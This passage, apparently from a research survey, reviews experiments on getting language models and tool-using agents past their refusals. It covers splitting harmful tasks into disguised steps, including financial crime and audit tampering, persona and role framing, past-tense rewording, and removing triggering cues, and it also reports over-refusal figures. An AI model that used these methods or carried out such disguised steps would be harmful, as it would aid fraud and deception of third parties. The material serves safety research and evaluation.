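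Picking the right option also falls short of getting usable help. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) instead uses 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 domains, with five subquestions for each goal. Two target models answer the same subquestions, and each target's answers are combined into a longer reply. Four judge models, which aren't told which target wrote which reply, then choose the one that would help more with the original goal. This can rank the targets by how much harmful help they give on open-ended tasks. But the better reply may still be of little use, and a ranking doesn't show whether either target adds anything to what a weak model could do alone.

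### Agents that act through tools

An agent is a model that uses tools, for instance to run commands, query a database or send messages. When Ana splits her question about the party, she has to combine the answers herself. An agent's steps change the files and accounts it works on, so the results accumulate there and nobody has to combine them.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built a benchmark called DecompBench to test this. It has 253 harmful tasks in a mock office network with a code repository, a database, file storage and a chat service. Nearly half of the tasks concern financial crime or tampering with audit records. Each agent first received the whole task as a direct request, then the same task as a series of three to nine steps (six on average) planned by GPT-4o. Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation before every step, as if each came from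 a different account, so the only trace of earlier steps was in the network.

A task counted as complete only if the agent met every condition on a checklist. Software checked about three-quarters of the conditions. GPT-4o judged the rest, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 91% of a sample of 150. The table gives percentages of the 253 tasks.

| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, in steps | Completed, whole task | Completed, in steps |
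|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

For the first six agents, the refusal rate fell from about 90% of tasks to between 6% and 17%, even though a task counted as refused if the agent refused any single step. Refusals fell for every agent and in all eight categories of harm. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model, refused few tasks to begin with.

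Most of the remaining failures on split tasks came from a lack of skill. Depending on the agent, between 68% and 97% of these failures involved no refusal. Agents sent badly formed commands, couldn't find the right table, or produced results too unconvincing to deceive anyone. In one case, an agent misread a colleague's reply, carried the wrong value through every later step and kept reporting success. In 57% of GPT-5-mini's failures, the first mistake came in the last third of the sequence, when the agent had often already done much of the work. Claude Opus 5 completed 43% of the split tasks but met 62% of the individual conditions, so counting only complete tasks understates what the agents did.

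GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, although stronger agents should complete more if skill is the main obstacle. After reading the records, Kothamasu and colleagues blame "overthinking", but refusals probably explain part of the gap too. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was 20 points lower than GPT-5-mini's, and its refusal rate was 11 points higher. Claude Opus 5's completion rate was 25 points lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's, and its refusal rate was 8 points higher. The effect of caution could be larger, because the study counts a refusal only when an agent explicitly declines. An agent that hesitated over a suspicious step and never finished it would be counted as lacking skill.

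Splitting a task hides its purpose but also gives the agent a plan, and the experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes of the rise in completed tasks. When given whole tasks, GPT-5-mini accepted about 12% of them, roughly 30 in each run, but completed none. Qwen3-Coder-30B accepted most of the whole tasks but completed only 15.7%, and it doubled that when it received them in steps. The planning evidently helped, and giving agents the same plan with its purpose stated openly could show how much, but Kothamasu and colleagues report no such test.

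One reported test used a weak model without restrictions, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It refused none of the whole tasks and completed none. This shows that removing refusals isn't enough, but it is a very low baseline. The model never received the tasks in steps, so its score doesn't show how well it would have done with GPT-4o's plan. Attackers can also download better models. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, completed 53% of the split tasks with its refusal training in place, more than either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. On this benchmark, an attacker with the hardware to run GLM-5.3 would have gained little by turning to those two.

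Kothamasu and colleagues ran the three smaller agents three times each but, to save money, ran the other four only once. Completion rates for the repeated agents varied by about 2 to 4 points between runs, far less than the effect of splitting. The 253 tasks were based on 101 handwritten templates, so many are similar, and the results may apply less well to other kinds of harm than one would expect from that many tasks.

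### Harmful tasks that agents accept whole

Results on two other benchmarks show that agents can be unsafe even when nobody splits a task, despite the zeros for whole tasks in DecompBench. OpenAgentSafety, from 2025, tests agents in a similar office setting, and MT-AgentRisk, from 2026, spreads harmful tasks over several turns of a conversation. Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their agents on the 99 OpenAgentSafety tasks in which they judged the user to be malicious, and on all 365 MT-AgentRisk tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed.

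| Agent | OpenAgentSafety, whole | MT-AgentRisk, whole | MT-AgentRisk, split | DecompBench, whole | DecompBench, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 58.6 | 32.6 | 48.5 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 44.7 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 65.7 | 29.6 | 50.7 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

On OpenAgentSafety, where the harmful tasks were not split, GPT-5-mini refused only 24% of them and completed 59%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 29% and was stopped by technical failures on another 40%, so its lower score is due more to those failures than to refusals. On MT-AgentRisk, the three agents refused between 20% and 55% of the tasks when given them whole. These are single runs, but the differences from DecompBench are too large to be noise. The prompts in these cases contained no trick and the agents' actions were harmful in themselves, so the agents simply failed to refuse.

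Splitting also raised completion less on MT-AgentRisk, by 13 to 21 points, than on DecompBench, where the increase was 68 points for GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker's gain from splitting depends heavily on how reliably the agent refuses the whole task, which varies a great deal between sets of harmful tasks.

Kothamasu and colleagues take the higher refusal rates as a sign that their whole tasks are more harmful. The rates could also be higher because the tasks state the harm more plainly, since they were all meant to be unmistakably malicious. The completion rates fit both explanations. If agents refuse in proportion to harm, the tasks they accept whole are mostly the milder ones. But if they refuse in proportion to how openly a request describes its harm, a malicious user could get serious help without splitting the task, just by wording it tersely.

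### Harmless steps and disguised ones

Splitting a task avoids being a jailbreak only if each step is acceptable by itself, and some experiments meet this condition better than others. Jones and colleagues' work meets it best, because the strong model did ordinary programming and the weak model did everything openly harmful. In Brown and colleagues' work, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each refused more than half of the subquestions, so many of those can't have passed as harmless with these models. Some of the paper's example subquestions on cybersecurity mention the attack outright. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the subquestions, and a better model would probably have made their harmful purpose less obvious.

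For DecompBench, Kothamasu and colleagues started from neutral actions, such as adding rows to a table, but found that a filter would often readily refuse an action once the task supplied real names and values. They therefore had GPT-4o write the steps so that no single one revealed the harmful purpose. To check the result, they showed all 1,522 steps, out of context, to three guard models that had not helped write them. Each guard model labelled about 97% of the steps as safe. A person who checked 150 of the labels agreed with between 95% and 99%, depending on the guard model.

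The remaining 3% amounts to about 46 steps, which could belong to as many as 18% of the tasks, so a provider that blocked every flagged step might interrupt a fair number of attacks. More importantly, the check measured how a step looks on its own. When Ana asks which evening her sister has the car, the answer is harmless whatever Ana does with it, but falsifying a financial record is harmful even if the instruction doesn't say that the record will be false. An agent that follows that instruction has done the prohibited thing without recognising it.

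By Wei and colleagues' definition, disguising a step this way is closer to a jailbreak than to decomposition, because someone has altered a restricted request to get it past the safeguards. A new employee might well carry out the same instruction, but the distinction matters to developers because a model that checked more carefully what a step does could in principle catch the falsified record, while checking a single answer more carefully would not reveal what Ana wants with the car. Kothamasu and colleagues don't count the two kinds of step separately, so their completion rates of 32% to 68% include an unknown share of disguised requests.

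## Experiments on giving the model or the user a role

Persona framing adds context to a request, whereas decomposition leaves it out. The added context can be a role for the model, as when the assistant speaks as the caterer, or an identity for the user, as when Ana says she is the caterer and the assistant can't check. It can also be a scenario, such as kitchen staff going over the week's orders, in which a question about Saturday would be routine. Scenarios usually include roles.

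Who adds the context also matters. Many applications put a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company running the application, before the conversation. The company can use it to make the model play a character or a professional, and the user may be unable to change it. If that user openly asks a harmful question and the model gives a prohibited answer, the user hasn't tricked the model.

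### Early experiments

*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) summarises early work from 2023 in which negative personas made models considerably more toxic, while positive ones gave only limited protection. Also in 2023, other researchers automated the writing of role prompts and got more harmful answers from the models of the time.

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied the user's identity instead. Llama 2 13B refused every request in a standard harmful set, so they had another model reword the requests less bluntly. Llama 2 then answered 39% of them. Next, they began each prompt with about 100 sentences in which the user claimed a trait, such as being altruistic or selfish. Of the users with good traits, only the curious one got significantly more answers. Most users with bad traits got fewer. Both kinds of description also tended to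 make the model refuse harmless requests. Few users would begin a conversation with 100 sentences about their own character, so this is weak evidence about a user who mentions a profession in passing.

Changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, had more effect. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues subtracted a pattern associated with selfish users, the answer rate rose from 39% to 52%. Subtracting a pattern associated with refusal raised it only to about 42%. A person typing into a chat window can't make either change. The scoring was rough, since any reply that began to answer or showed willingness counted as an answer. The people who checked the scoring agreed with one another only modestly.

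### Characters in long conversations

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, from small open-weight ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the system prompt to assign each model one of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the office manager Michael Scott and the murderous computer HAL 9000. Each model then held conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some were interviews with the character, and others covered everyday tasks such as recipes and travel plans.

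To find out how conversation length affected refusals, the researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from the beginning to the end, and asked the same test questions at each point. The questions came from XSTest, which mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that resemble them, such as how to kill a Python script.

At the start, models with a role answered more harmful questions and refused more harmless ones than the same models without a role. The roles therefore made the models worse at telling the two kinds of question apart, not simply more permissive. As the conversations went on, the models with roles refused more harmful questions and approached the refusal rate of the models without them. In the interviews, though, they also refused more harmless questions. The differences were smaller in larger models but didn't disappear.

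The change most likely happened because the models gradually stopped playing the role. Their replies came to sound less like the character and more like their default assistant, a persona that other researchers have traced to a direction inside models called the assistant axis. The conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats, so the early results are more relevant to ordinary use. The conversations were also harmless until the test question, and the results might differ if the user kept pushing the character towards something harmful.

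The scoring makes it hard to tell how much harm the extra answers could do. An automated judge counted a reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined, so any other reply in character counted as an answer. In one example, a small model playing Michael Scott interpreted a question about shooting a politician as one about exposing him, so its reply gave no help with a murder. Some refusals were also in character. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, wouldn't give out Minnie Mouse's address because Juno wasn't a Disney character's personal assistant. XSTest also labels some very basic questions unsafe, including one about what kind of drug crack is. The experiment shows that roles change when models decline, but not that the answers gave useful help with a crime.

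### Fewer refusals of a harmless task

A persona can also reduce over-refusal. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on language models. In one, each participant is assigned to a group and divides points between that group and another. People tend to favour their own group even though the groups are arbitrary. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B often refused to divide the points.

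Bose tried the task without a persona and with two one-sentence personas in the system prompt, one describing someone warm and cooperative and the other someone sceptical and independent-minded. The groups were based either on a preference for one of two painters, as in the original experiment, or on a coin flip. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. The table gives the percentage of 160 trials in which the model refused.

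| Groups | Experiment named | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painters | No | 14.4 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Painters | Yes | 23.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Coin flip | No | 19.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Coin flip | Yes | 10.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Bose writes that the model refused 5 to 12 times more often without a persona, but in the last row the ratio is only about 2.6. Still, the model refused less often with a persona in every row, and this was true of two personas with nearly opposite traits. This suggests that having a persona mattered more than its particular personality.

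The result covers one model and one harmless task, so it doesn't show that either persona would have made gpt-oss-120B answer a harmful request. By contrast, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that their characters made models refuse harmless questions more often. The effect of a persona on over-refusal may well depend on the task and the character.

The scenario seems to have mattered too. Naming the experiment raised refusals for the painter groups and lowered them for the coin-flip groups when there was no persona. Bose suggests the name made the invented groups look more clearly like a harmless exercise. These shifts are less certain than the effect of the personas because the margins of error are as large as 7 points.

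Bose almost missed the refusals. The software looked for phrases with straight apostrophes, but the model had used curly ones, so the refusals were first recorded as unreadable answers.

### Professional roles in research agents

Counting refusals by their phrasing also causes problems in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). The study covers agents that search the web and write a report, mainly an open-source one called WebThinker. WebThinker uses one language model in several roles, such as planner, web explorer and writing assistant. The software assigns these roles, and the user only submits a question.

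Chen and colleagues gave WebThinker, an agent built on the model QwQ-32B, questions from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. They counted a question as answered if the reply contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. QwQ-32B answered 7% of the questions by itself and 49% as part of the agent.

To find out how much the roles contributed, they compared three conditions:

- With the plain harmful question, the success rate was 9.9%.
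- With a role prompt added to the same question, it was between 13% and 22%, depending on the role.
- With tasks that the agent would assign to each role, derived from the harmful question, it was between 51% and 76%.

The comparison by Chen and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that assigning roles fundamentally changes the model's willingness to produce harmful content. The role prompt alone added 3 to 12 percentage points. The much larger rise came when they also replaced the question with a task, which changed the wording and gave the model only part of the work. Kothamasu and colleagues got a similarly large drop in refusals just by splitting tasks. Chen and colleagues could have measured what the job titles added by giving the model the same tasks without them.

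The list of refusal phrases is an unreliable measure here. When the agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, 87% of its replies contained no listed phrase, but only 32% counted as successes when a model judged whether each reply was a refusal. On another set of harmful requests, JailbreakBench, the phrase list apparently undercounted successes for QwQ-32B, giving a rate of 12% compared with the judge's 35%. Both measures rose in both cases when the models worked as agents, so the evidence that agents refuse less is stronger than the evidence for how much less.

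The user didn't need a trick or a plan for splitting the task, because the agent itself split the question, assigned the professional roles and combined the results. Its final report could contain all of the prohibited content, unlike the answers to Ana's three innocent questions.

### Roles that increase refusal

Developers can also use a role to make a model refuse more harmful requests. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) gave models a "Safety Monitor" role, and the refusal rate on JailbreakBench rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. Their full results for Qwen2.5-7B, starting from its default system prompt, show a slightly smaller rise, from 55.7% to 69.6%. In one of their examples, a model with the safety role resisted a prompt that told it to play a character free of all rules.

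The benefit depended on the model. On the same test, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 19.0% to 29.1%, which still left it answering most of the requests, and Mistral 7B stayed at 68.4%. Two reasoning models, made by training Llama and Qwen models on the output of DeepSeek-R1, refused almost nothing under any role. Hu and colleagues think this training erased the earlier refusal training. A role apparently helps only if the model already has some tendency to refuse.

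Roles also reduced accuracy. Hu and colleagues tested expert roles on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and in one comparison accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short role description and to 66.3% with a long one. For Llama 3.1 8B, expert roles reduced accuracy from 68.4% to 46.3%. These tests used subject-expert roles rather than the Safety Monitor, whose effect on accuracy could be different. The safety tests contained only harmful requests, so they don't measure how many harmless requests the Safety Monitor would have refused.

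One way to limit the loss of accuracy is to use a role only where it helps. Hu and colleagues trained a small add-on to imitate the answers a model gave in its various expert roles, along with a switch that turns the add-on off for questions where a role doesn't help. Without a role prompt, Qwen2.5-7B then refused 62.0% of the JailbreakBench requests, up from 55.7%, and its MMLU score didn't change. Llama's refusal rates didn't change, so the method preserved accuracy more reliably than it improved safety.

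### Training a protective role into a model

Pang and colleagues proposed making a protective role permanent. They had a large model, Qwen3-Max, invent a kind, honest and competent character and answer 609 questions from personality tests and a survey of values as that character. Qwen3-Max also turned the questions into everyday situations, such as joining a neighbour's gathering, and answered those in character. Pang and colleagues added 240 in-character refusals of harmful requests and trained six small models on the combined data. The training examples never described the character, so the models had to learn it from the answers.

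For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal amount of text made up of ordinary conversations and refusals of the same 240 requests, written without a role. The table compares this ordinary training with the role training. "Attacks" is the average success rate over five sets of harmful requests, some with jailbreaks. "Prefilled" is the success rate when the attacker writes an agreeable opening to the model's reply and lets it continue. "Harmless" is the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered fully, so higher is better. All figures are percentages.

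| Model | Attacks, ordinary | Attacks, role | Prefilled, ordinary | Prefilled, role | Harmless, ordinary | Harmless, role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 7.7 | 1.8 | 65.1 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 15.3 | 8.7 | 42.6 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.1 | 14.4 | 41.3 | 19.6 | 24.0 | 35.6 |
| LRC-4B | 22.2 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 | 49.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 20.6 | 21.9 | 17.2 | 28.6 | 26.4 | 42.8 |
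| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.9 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 56.8 | 66.4 |

The role training did best against prefilled replies. A model that has mainly learned to begin with "I cannot" loses that protection when someone else writes the beginning, whereas the role seems to influence the rest of the reply too. The role training also led to less over-refusal than the ordinary training in five of the six models. Average scores on nine tests of general ability never fell by more than about 0.2 points.

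The results are weaker for the two "Instruct" models, which had already learned to follow instructions and to refuse. Ordinary training protected both slightly better than role training did against the usual attacks. Role training also left Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct more vulnerable to prefilled replies than it had been before any extra training, when these attacks succeeded 22.5% of the time. Commercial chat models have had far more refusal training than any of these six, so it is unclear how much a protective role would add.

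After role training, the models still refused many questions they should have answered. Llama3.1-8B fully answered only 54% of the harmless ones. Pang and colleagues report that the original models answered most such questions, but they compare role training only with ordinary training. Their comparison therefore shows that role training did less damage than ordinary training, but the damage may still have been substantial.

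Putting the character's description in LRC-4B's system prompt reduced the average success rate of attacks from 37.2% to 33.0%, whereas role training reduced it to 18.8%. But the role-trained model had also seen 240 refusals, and ordinary training with those refusals and no role reduced the rate to 22.2%. The comparison therefore doesn't by itself show that training a role into a model works much better than describing one.

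Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, trained a model to disagree with 66 statements of undesirable traits, such as "I insult people". The training included no harmful requests or refusals. During training, an algorithm altered the model's internal activations to push it towards agreeing, but the model still learned to disagree.

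On Qwen3-8B, this reduced attack success to nearly zero for open requests and five kinds of jailbreak, with little loss on tests of ability. Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful rose from 53% to 66%, a 13-point increase, although Merzouk and colleagues call the new rate close to the original. The usual version of the method, which trains on thousands of harmful requests, made the model refuse 99% of these harmless requests when it reduced attack success to a similar level. Merzouk and colleagues didn't design an attack against their own training, so a determined attacker might do better than the five methods they tried.

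### Role, traits and instructions

Most of these experiments can't show whether the role or something else in the prompt made the difference. Suppose Ana tells the assistant that it is the caterer, that it loves to chat and that it should answer every question about Saturday. These are a role, a personality trait and an instruction. If the assistant then reveals the party, Ana can't tell which of the three was responsible.

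Bose's personas described traits in wording that came close to giving orders. In another experiment, the model had to decide whether to grant someone a favour that required a sacrifice. It always did with the agreeable persona and almost never did with the disagreeable one, whether or not the other person had done it a favour first. Bose therefore attributes the results to the two particular sentences used as personas, not to agreeableness. The fall in refusals is harder to explain this way, because both sentences caused it and neither mentioned refusing. Giving the model any identity at all could have this effect, which Bose suggests testing with a persona that consists only of a name.

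Luz de Araujo and colleagues described several of the fictional characters as manipulative, which might make a model more willing to help with something harmful. Their description of HAL 9000 included his most famous line, a polite refusal to do as he is asked, which could make a model refuse more. An average over these eight characters can't separate the effect of playing a role from the effects of the particular characters.

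The Safety Monitor's effect probably came mostly from the content of the role. Refusal rates hardly changed when averaged over Hu and colleagues' twelve personas, so having a role made little difference on average. A minimal version of the Safety Monitor raised refusals on JailbreakBench by 8.9 points, and the long version raised them by 17.7. The long version described the role more fully, but it also gave the model more instructions, and a list of the same rules without a job title might have worked just as well.

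Merzouk and colleagues came closest to testing the traits directly. They repeated their training with traits unrelated to safety, with agreement and disagreement assigned at random, and with the answers reversed, so that the model learned to endorse bad traits and reject good ones. All of these versions could also eventually make attacks rare, but the models lost much more of their general ability. Among versions trained until attacks succeeded no more than 5% of the time, the original scored at least 19% higher on a short knowledge test than any of the others. The right traits therefore helped to preserve the model's abilities. But low attack success is poor evidence that a model has acquired a good character, since training it to approve of insulting people also made attacks rare.

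A cleaner experiment would vary the role, the scenario and the instructions independently. One factorial study has done this and also measured what changes inside the model.

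## Experiments on rewording the request

Assigning a new role nearly always changes the wording of a request too, so experiments on roles can't isolate the effect of wording. In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion left roles out and changed little besides the verb tense. All the models they tested now have successors, so the reported success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the researchers also tested whether more training could fix the problem.

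### A change of tense

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each one into a question about the past. They tried up to 20 versions of each question and counted a request as a success if any version got an unsafe answer. They then repeated this with the future tense. The table gives success rates in percent for seven of the ten models, as judged by GPT-4.

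| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |

A single attempt is a fairer comparison with the direct request than 20 attempts, which give a model many chances to comply. On GPT-4o, one past-tense attempt succeeded for 57% of requests. If every request had had a 57% chance on every attempt, 20 attempts would have succeeded for practically all of them. The rate levelled off at 88%, so some requests must have been much harder than others. The harder ones were mostly about harassment, disinformation and sexual content, while requests about malware and fraud nearly always succeeded on most models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that the harder requests contain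 more conspicuous words, which are enough to trigger a refusal in any tense.

Llama-3 8B did best, but it was also the only model with a system prompt designed to encourage refusals. R2D2 did worst even though its developers had trained it to resist strings of gibberish, an older kind of jailbreak. GPT-4o also resisted such strings, but this evidently didn't protect it against a simple change of tense. By the stricter Llama-3 judge, strings that researchers had developed on another model succeeded for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% on GPT-4o. Rewording requests in the past tense succeeded for 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o.

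Past-tense requests also worked on the two o1 models, which reason before answering. Summaries of their reasoning often included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the models still answered because it concerned the past. Their answers were often less useful to an attacker, for example general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself. The weakness extended beyond refusal training to the filters OpenAI had put in front of these models, which blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

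### What more refusal examples can fix

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense questions paired with refusals. The questions came from 50 of the 100 requests, and they tested the model on the other 50. They mixed in ordinary conversations to keep the model from refusing everything, and varied the proportions. The table shows the past-tense success rate after 20 attempts and the share of harmless requests on similar topics that the model refused, both in percent.

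| Refusals in the extra training | Past-tense success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had refused these requests in the present tense but answered many of them in the past tense. Extra training on a few hundred examples closed this gap, even for requests that weren't in the training. Refusals thus seem to carry over well to new requests in a familiar form, but poorly to requests in an unfamiliar form. However, the new requests weren't very different from the ones in the training, because both came from the same ten categories of harm.

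This fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also considered whether models treat history as less harmful than plans for the future. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

With 5% refusals in the training mix, the past-tense questions stopped working, but the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from 3% to 22%. The 2% mix was a better compromise. Past-tense questions succeeded slightly less often than with Llama-3 8B, and the model mistakenly refused far fewer harmless requests (6% against 19%). Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off. They didn't separately test harmless questions about history, which this training seems most likely to affect. A developer also has to know about a form of rewording before adding examples of it.

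### An audit of the test requests

If refusals depend so much on wording, a test that words each request only one way can make a model look safer than it is. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, make this criticism of AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests. Researchers have built other tests from these sets, including JailbreakBench, which supplied the requests for the past-tense study.

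Many of AdvBench's 520 requests are nearly the same. Golchin and Wetter used a language model to score how similar the requests were, with 1 as the maximum, and over 45% had at least one near-duplicate at a threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal number of school maths problems. Some of this difference may be due to format, since many of the safety requests begin with the same words. Near-duplicates still distort a test, because a model that has learned to refuse one of them gets credit for all of them. In HarmBench, only 16% of requests were duplicated at the looser threshold.

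The requests are also full of triggering cues, including phrases about stealing or not getting caught, which tend to make their purpose obvious. Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely write like this. They support this plausible claim with general accounts of how attackers behave, but don't compare the datasets with a sample of real malicious requests.

To find out how much the cues mattered, the researchers had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests without the cues and gave both versions to ten models. They used the 207 AdvBench requests that remained after they removed near-duplicates, and 288 requests from StrongREJECT, which they had not used to design the method. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

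| Dataset | Original, mean | Rewritten, mean | Rewritten, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86 | 87.54 | 79.7 to 95.7 |
| HarmBench | 10.55 | 79.10 | 70.5 to 89.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54 | 88.06 | 74.0 to 96.5 |

These rates are for one rewritten version of each request. The rate rose sharply for every model, including Gemini 3 Pro, where it went from 1.9% to 82.6% on AdvBench. A low success rate on the original requests therefore mainly shows that a model refuses direct requests, and is poor evidence of what it will do when a request is less direct.

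Kothamasu and colleagues' agents refused whole tasks much more often in DecompBench than in two other benchmarks. If the rewritten requests in Golchin and Wetter's audit were as harmful as the originals, their results make it more likely that the DecompBench tasks simply stated the harm more plainly.

### Whether the rewritten requests kept their harm

That condition is hard to check because the rewriting both replaced loaded words with neutral ones and moved real people and places into invented settings, such as a game. An invented setting is a kind of persona framing, so the results don't show how much of the increase came from removing the cues. Golchin and Wetter could have tested the two changes separately. They could also have had GPT-5.1 reword the requests but keep the cues, to see whether rewording alone made a difference.

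The new setting matters more for some harms than for others. A cake recipe works just as well when a character in a story gives it, but an insult against an invented people becomes an insult against a real one only when someone changes the names. They do this outside the model, as Ben did when he replaced "dinner" with "Ana's surprise party". Some of the answers that Golchin and Wetter counted as successes may have been acceptable as written, and their main results don't distinguish between kinds of harm.

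To guard against this problem, they counted an answer as a success only if it was unsafe with respect to the original aim and its details were usable in the real world with reasonable changes. GPT-5.1 judged both criteria, but it had also written the requests, so it might have missed cases where it had failed to preserve the original meaning. On a sample of 100 answers, it agreed with the majority of three human experts 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality. Pairs of experts agreed with each other 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality.

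The practicality test made little difference, since GPT-5.1 rejected fewer than 2% of the unsafe answers as impractical, on average. If most answers in the sample were practical, a judge that approved every one would also have agreed with the experts most of the time. But judging errors of around 10% are far too small to explain a rise from 4% to 88%, so the effect is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

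Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, a data-labelling company that could benefit if developers decided they needed better safety data. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

### What the model would hand over

Golchin and Wetter conclude that triggering cues largely drive refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found signs that the content of a request matters too. Door-in-the-face is a technique from social psychology in which someone asks for too much, is refused and then asks for less. With people, the first refusal makes the second request somewhat more likely to succeed.

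The technique keeps the wording of the smaller request and changes only what comes before it. Jordan first tried it on nine commercial models with 60 questions that each asked for one critical opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its problems. The results varied greatly. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing a larger request. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Asking an ordinary factual question on the same topic first made all nine models less likely to give the opinion.

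Jordan then tested six of the models on requests from public benchmarks. For each model, Jordan chose requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered, which gave 399 combinations of model and request. Asking for more first did not make any model answer significantly more often. The largest increase was 4 points, and Claude Opus 5 answered 13 points less often than when asked directly. Jordan left out the openly harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show how the technique would work on those.

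One set of questions asked only for opinions, whereas most of the refused benchmark requests asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan replaced each of 265 requests for usable material with a request to explain the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new requests on all four attempts. Based on how often the models had answered the original requests, Jordan estimates that only about 29 would have been answered all four times if the change had made no difference.

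A request that asks for different content doesn't count as rewording here. For example, an assistant that won't give Ana her guest list can still tell her how people usually organise surprise parties. If models refuse the first request and answer the second, their refusals depend at least partly on the content they would provide, as a developer would hope.

However, the new requests were also worded differently and may have contained fewer triggering cues. Jordan acknowledges that the study lacks a control that rewords each request but still asks for the same thing. An experiment could vary the cues and the content separately, but neither Jordan nor Golchin and Wetter did this.

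The past-tense study has the same weakness. It turned commands to produce something into questions about how people had done it, so some answers may have been history or general information that was fine to give. The method sometimes worked less well on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event, and usually worked well on requests that needed only general knowledge. The future-tense questions could have been a partial control if they changed the requests in the same way. But the paper's appendix prints the past-tense instructions in place of the future-tense ones, apparently by mistake, so readers can't check whether they did.

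### Harmless words that lead to refusals

Training on examples can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Suppose Ana's friends train the assistant to decline the question "Is there a surprise party for me on Saturday?" It may learn to associate refusal with "for me on Saturday" and then decline to tell Ana whether a parcel is due for her that day.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in small open-weight models. They use "refusal trigger" to mean the harmless part of a harmful training request. Unlike a triggering cue, which has an openly harmful meaning, a refusal trigger leads to refusals only because it appeared in harmful examples.

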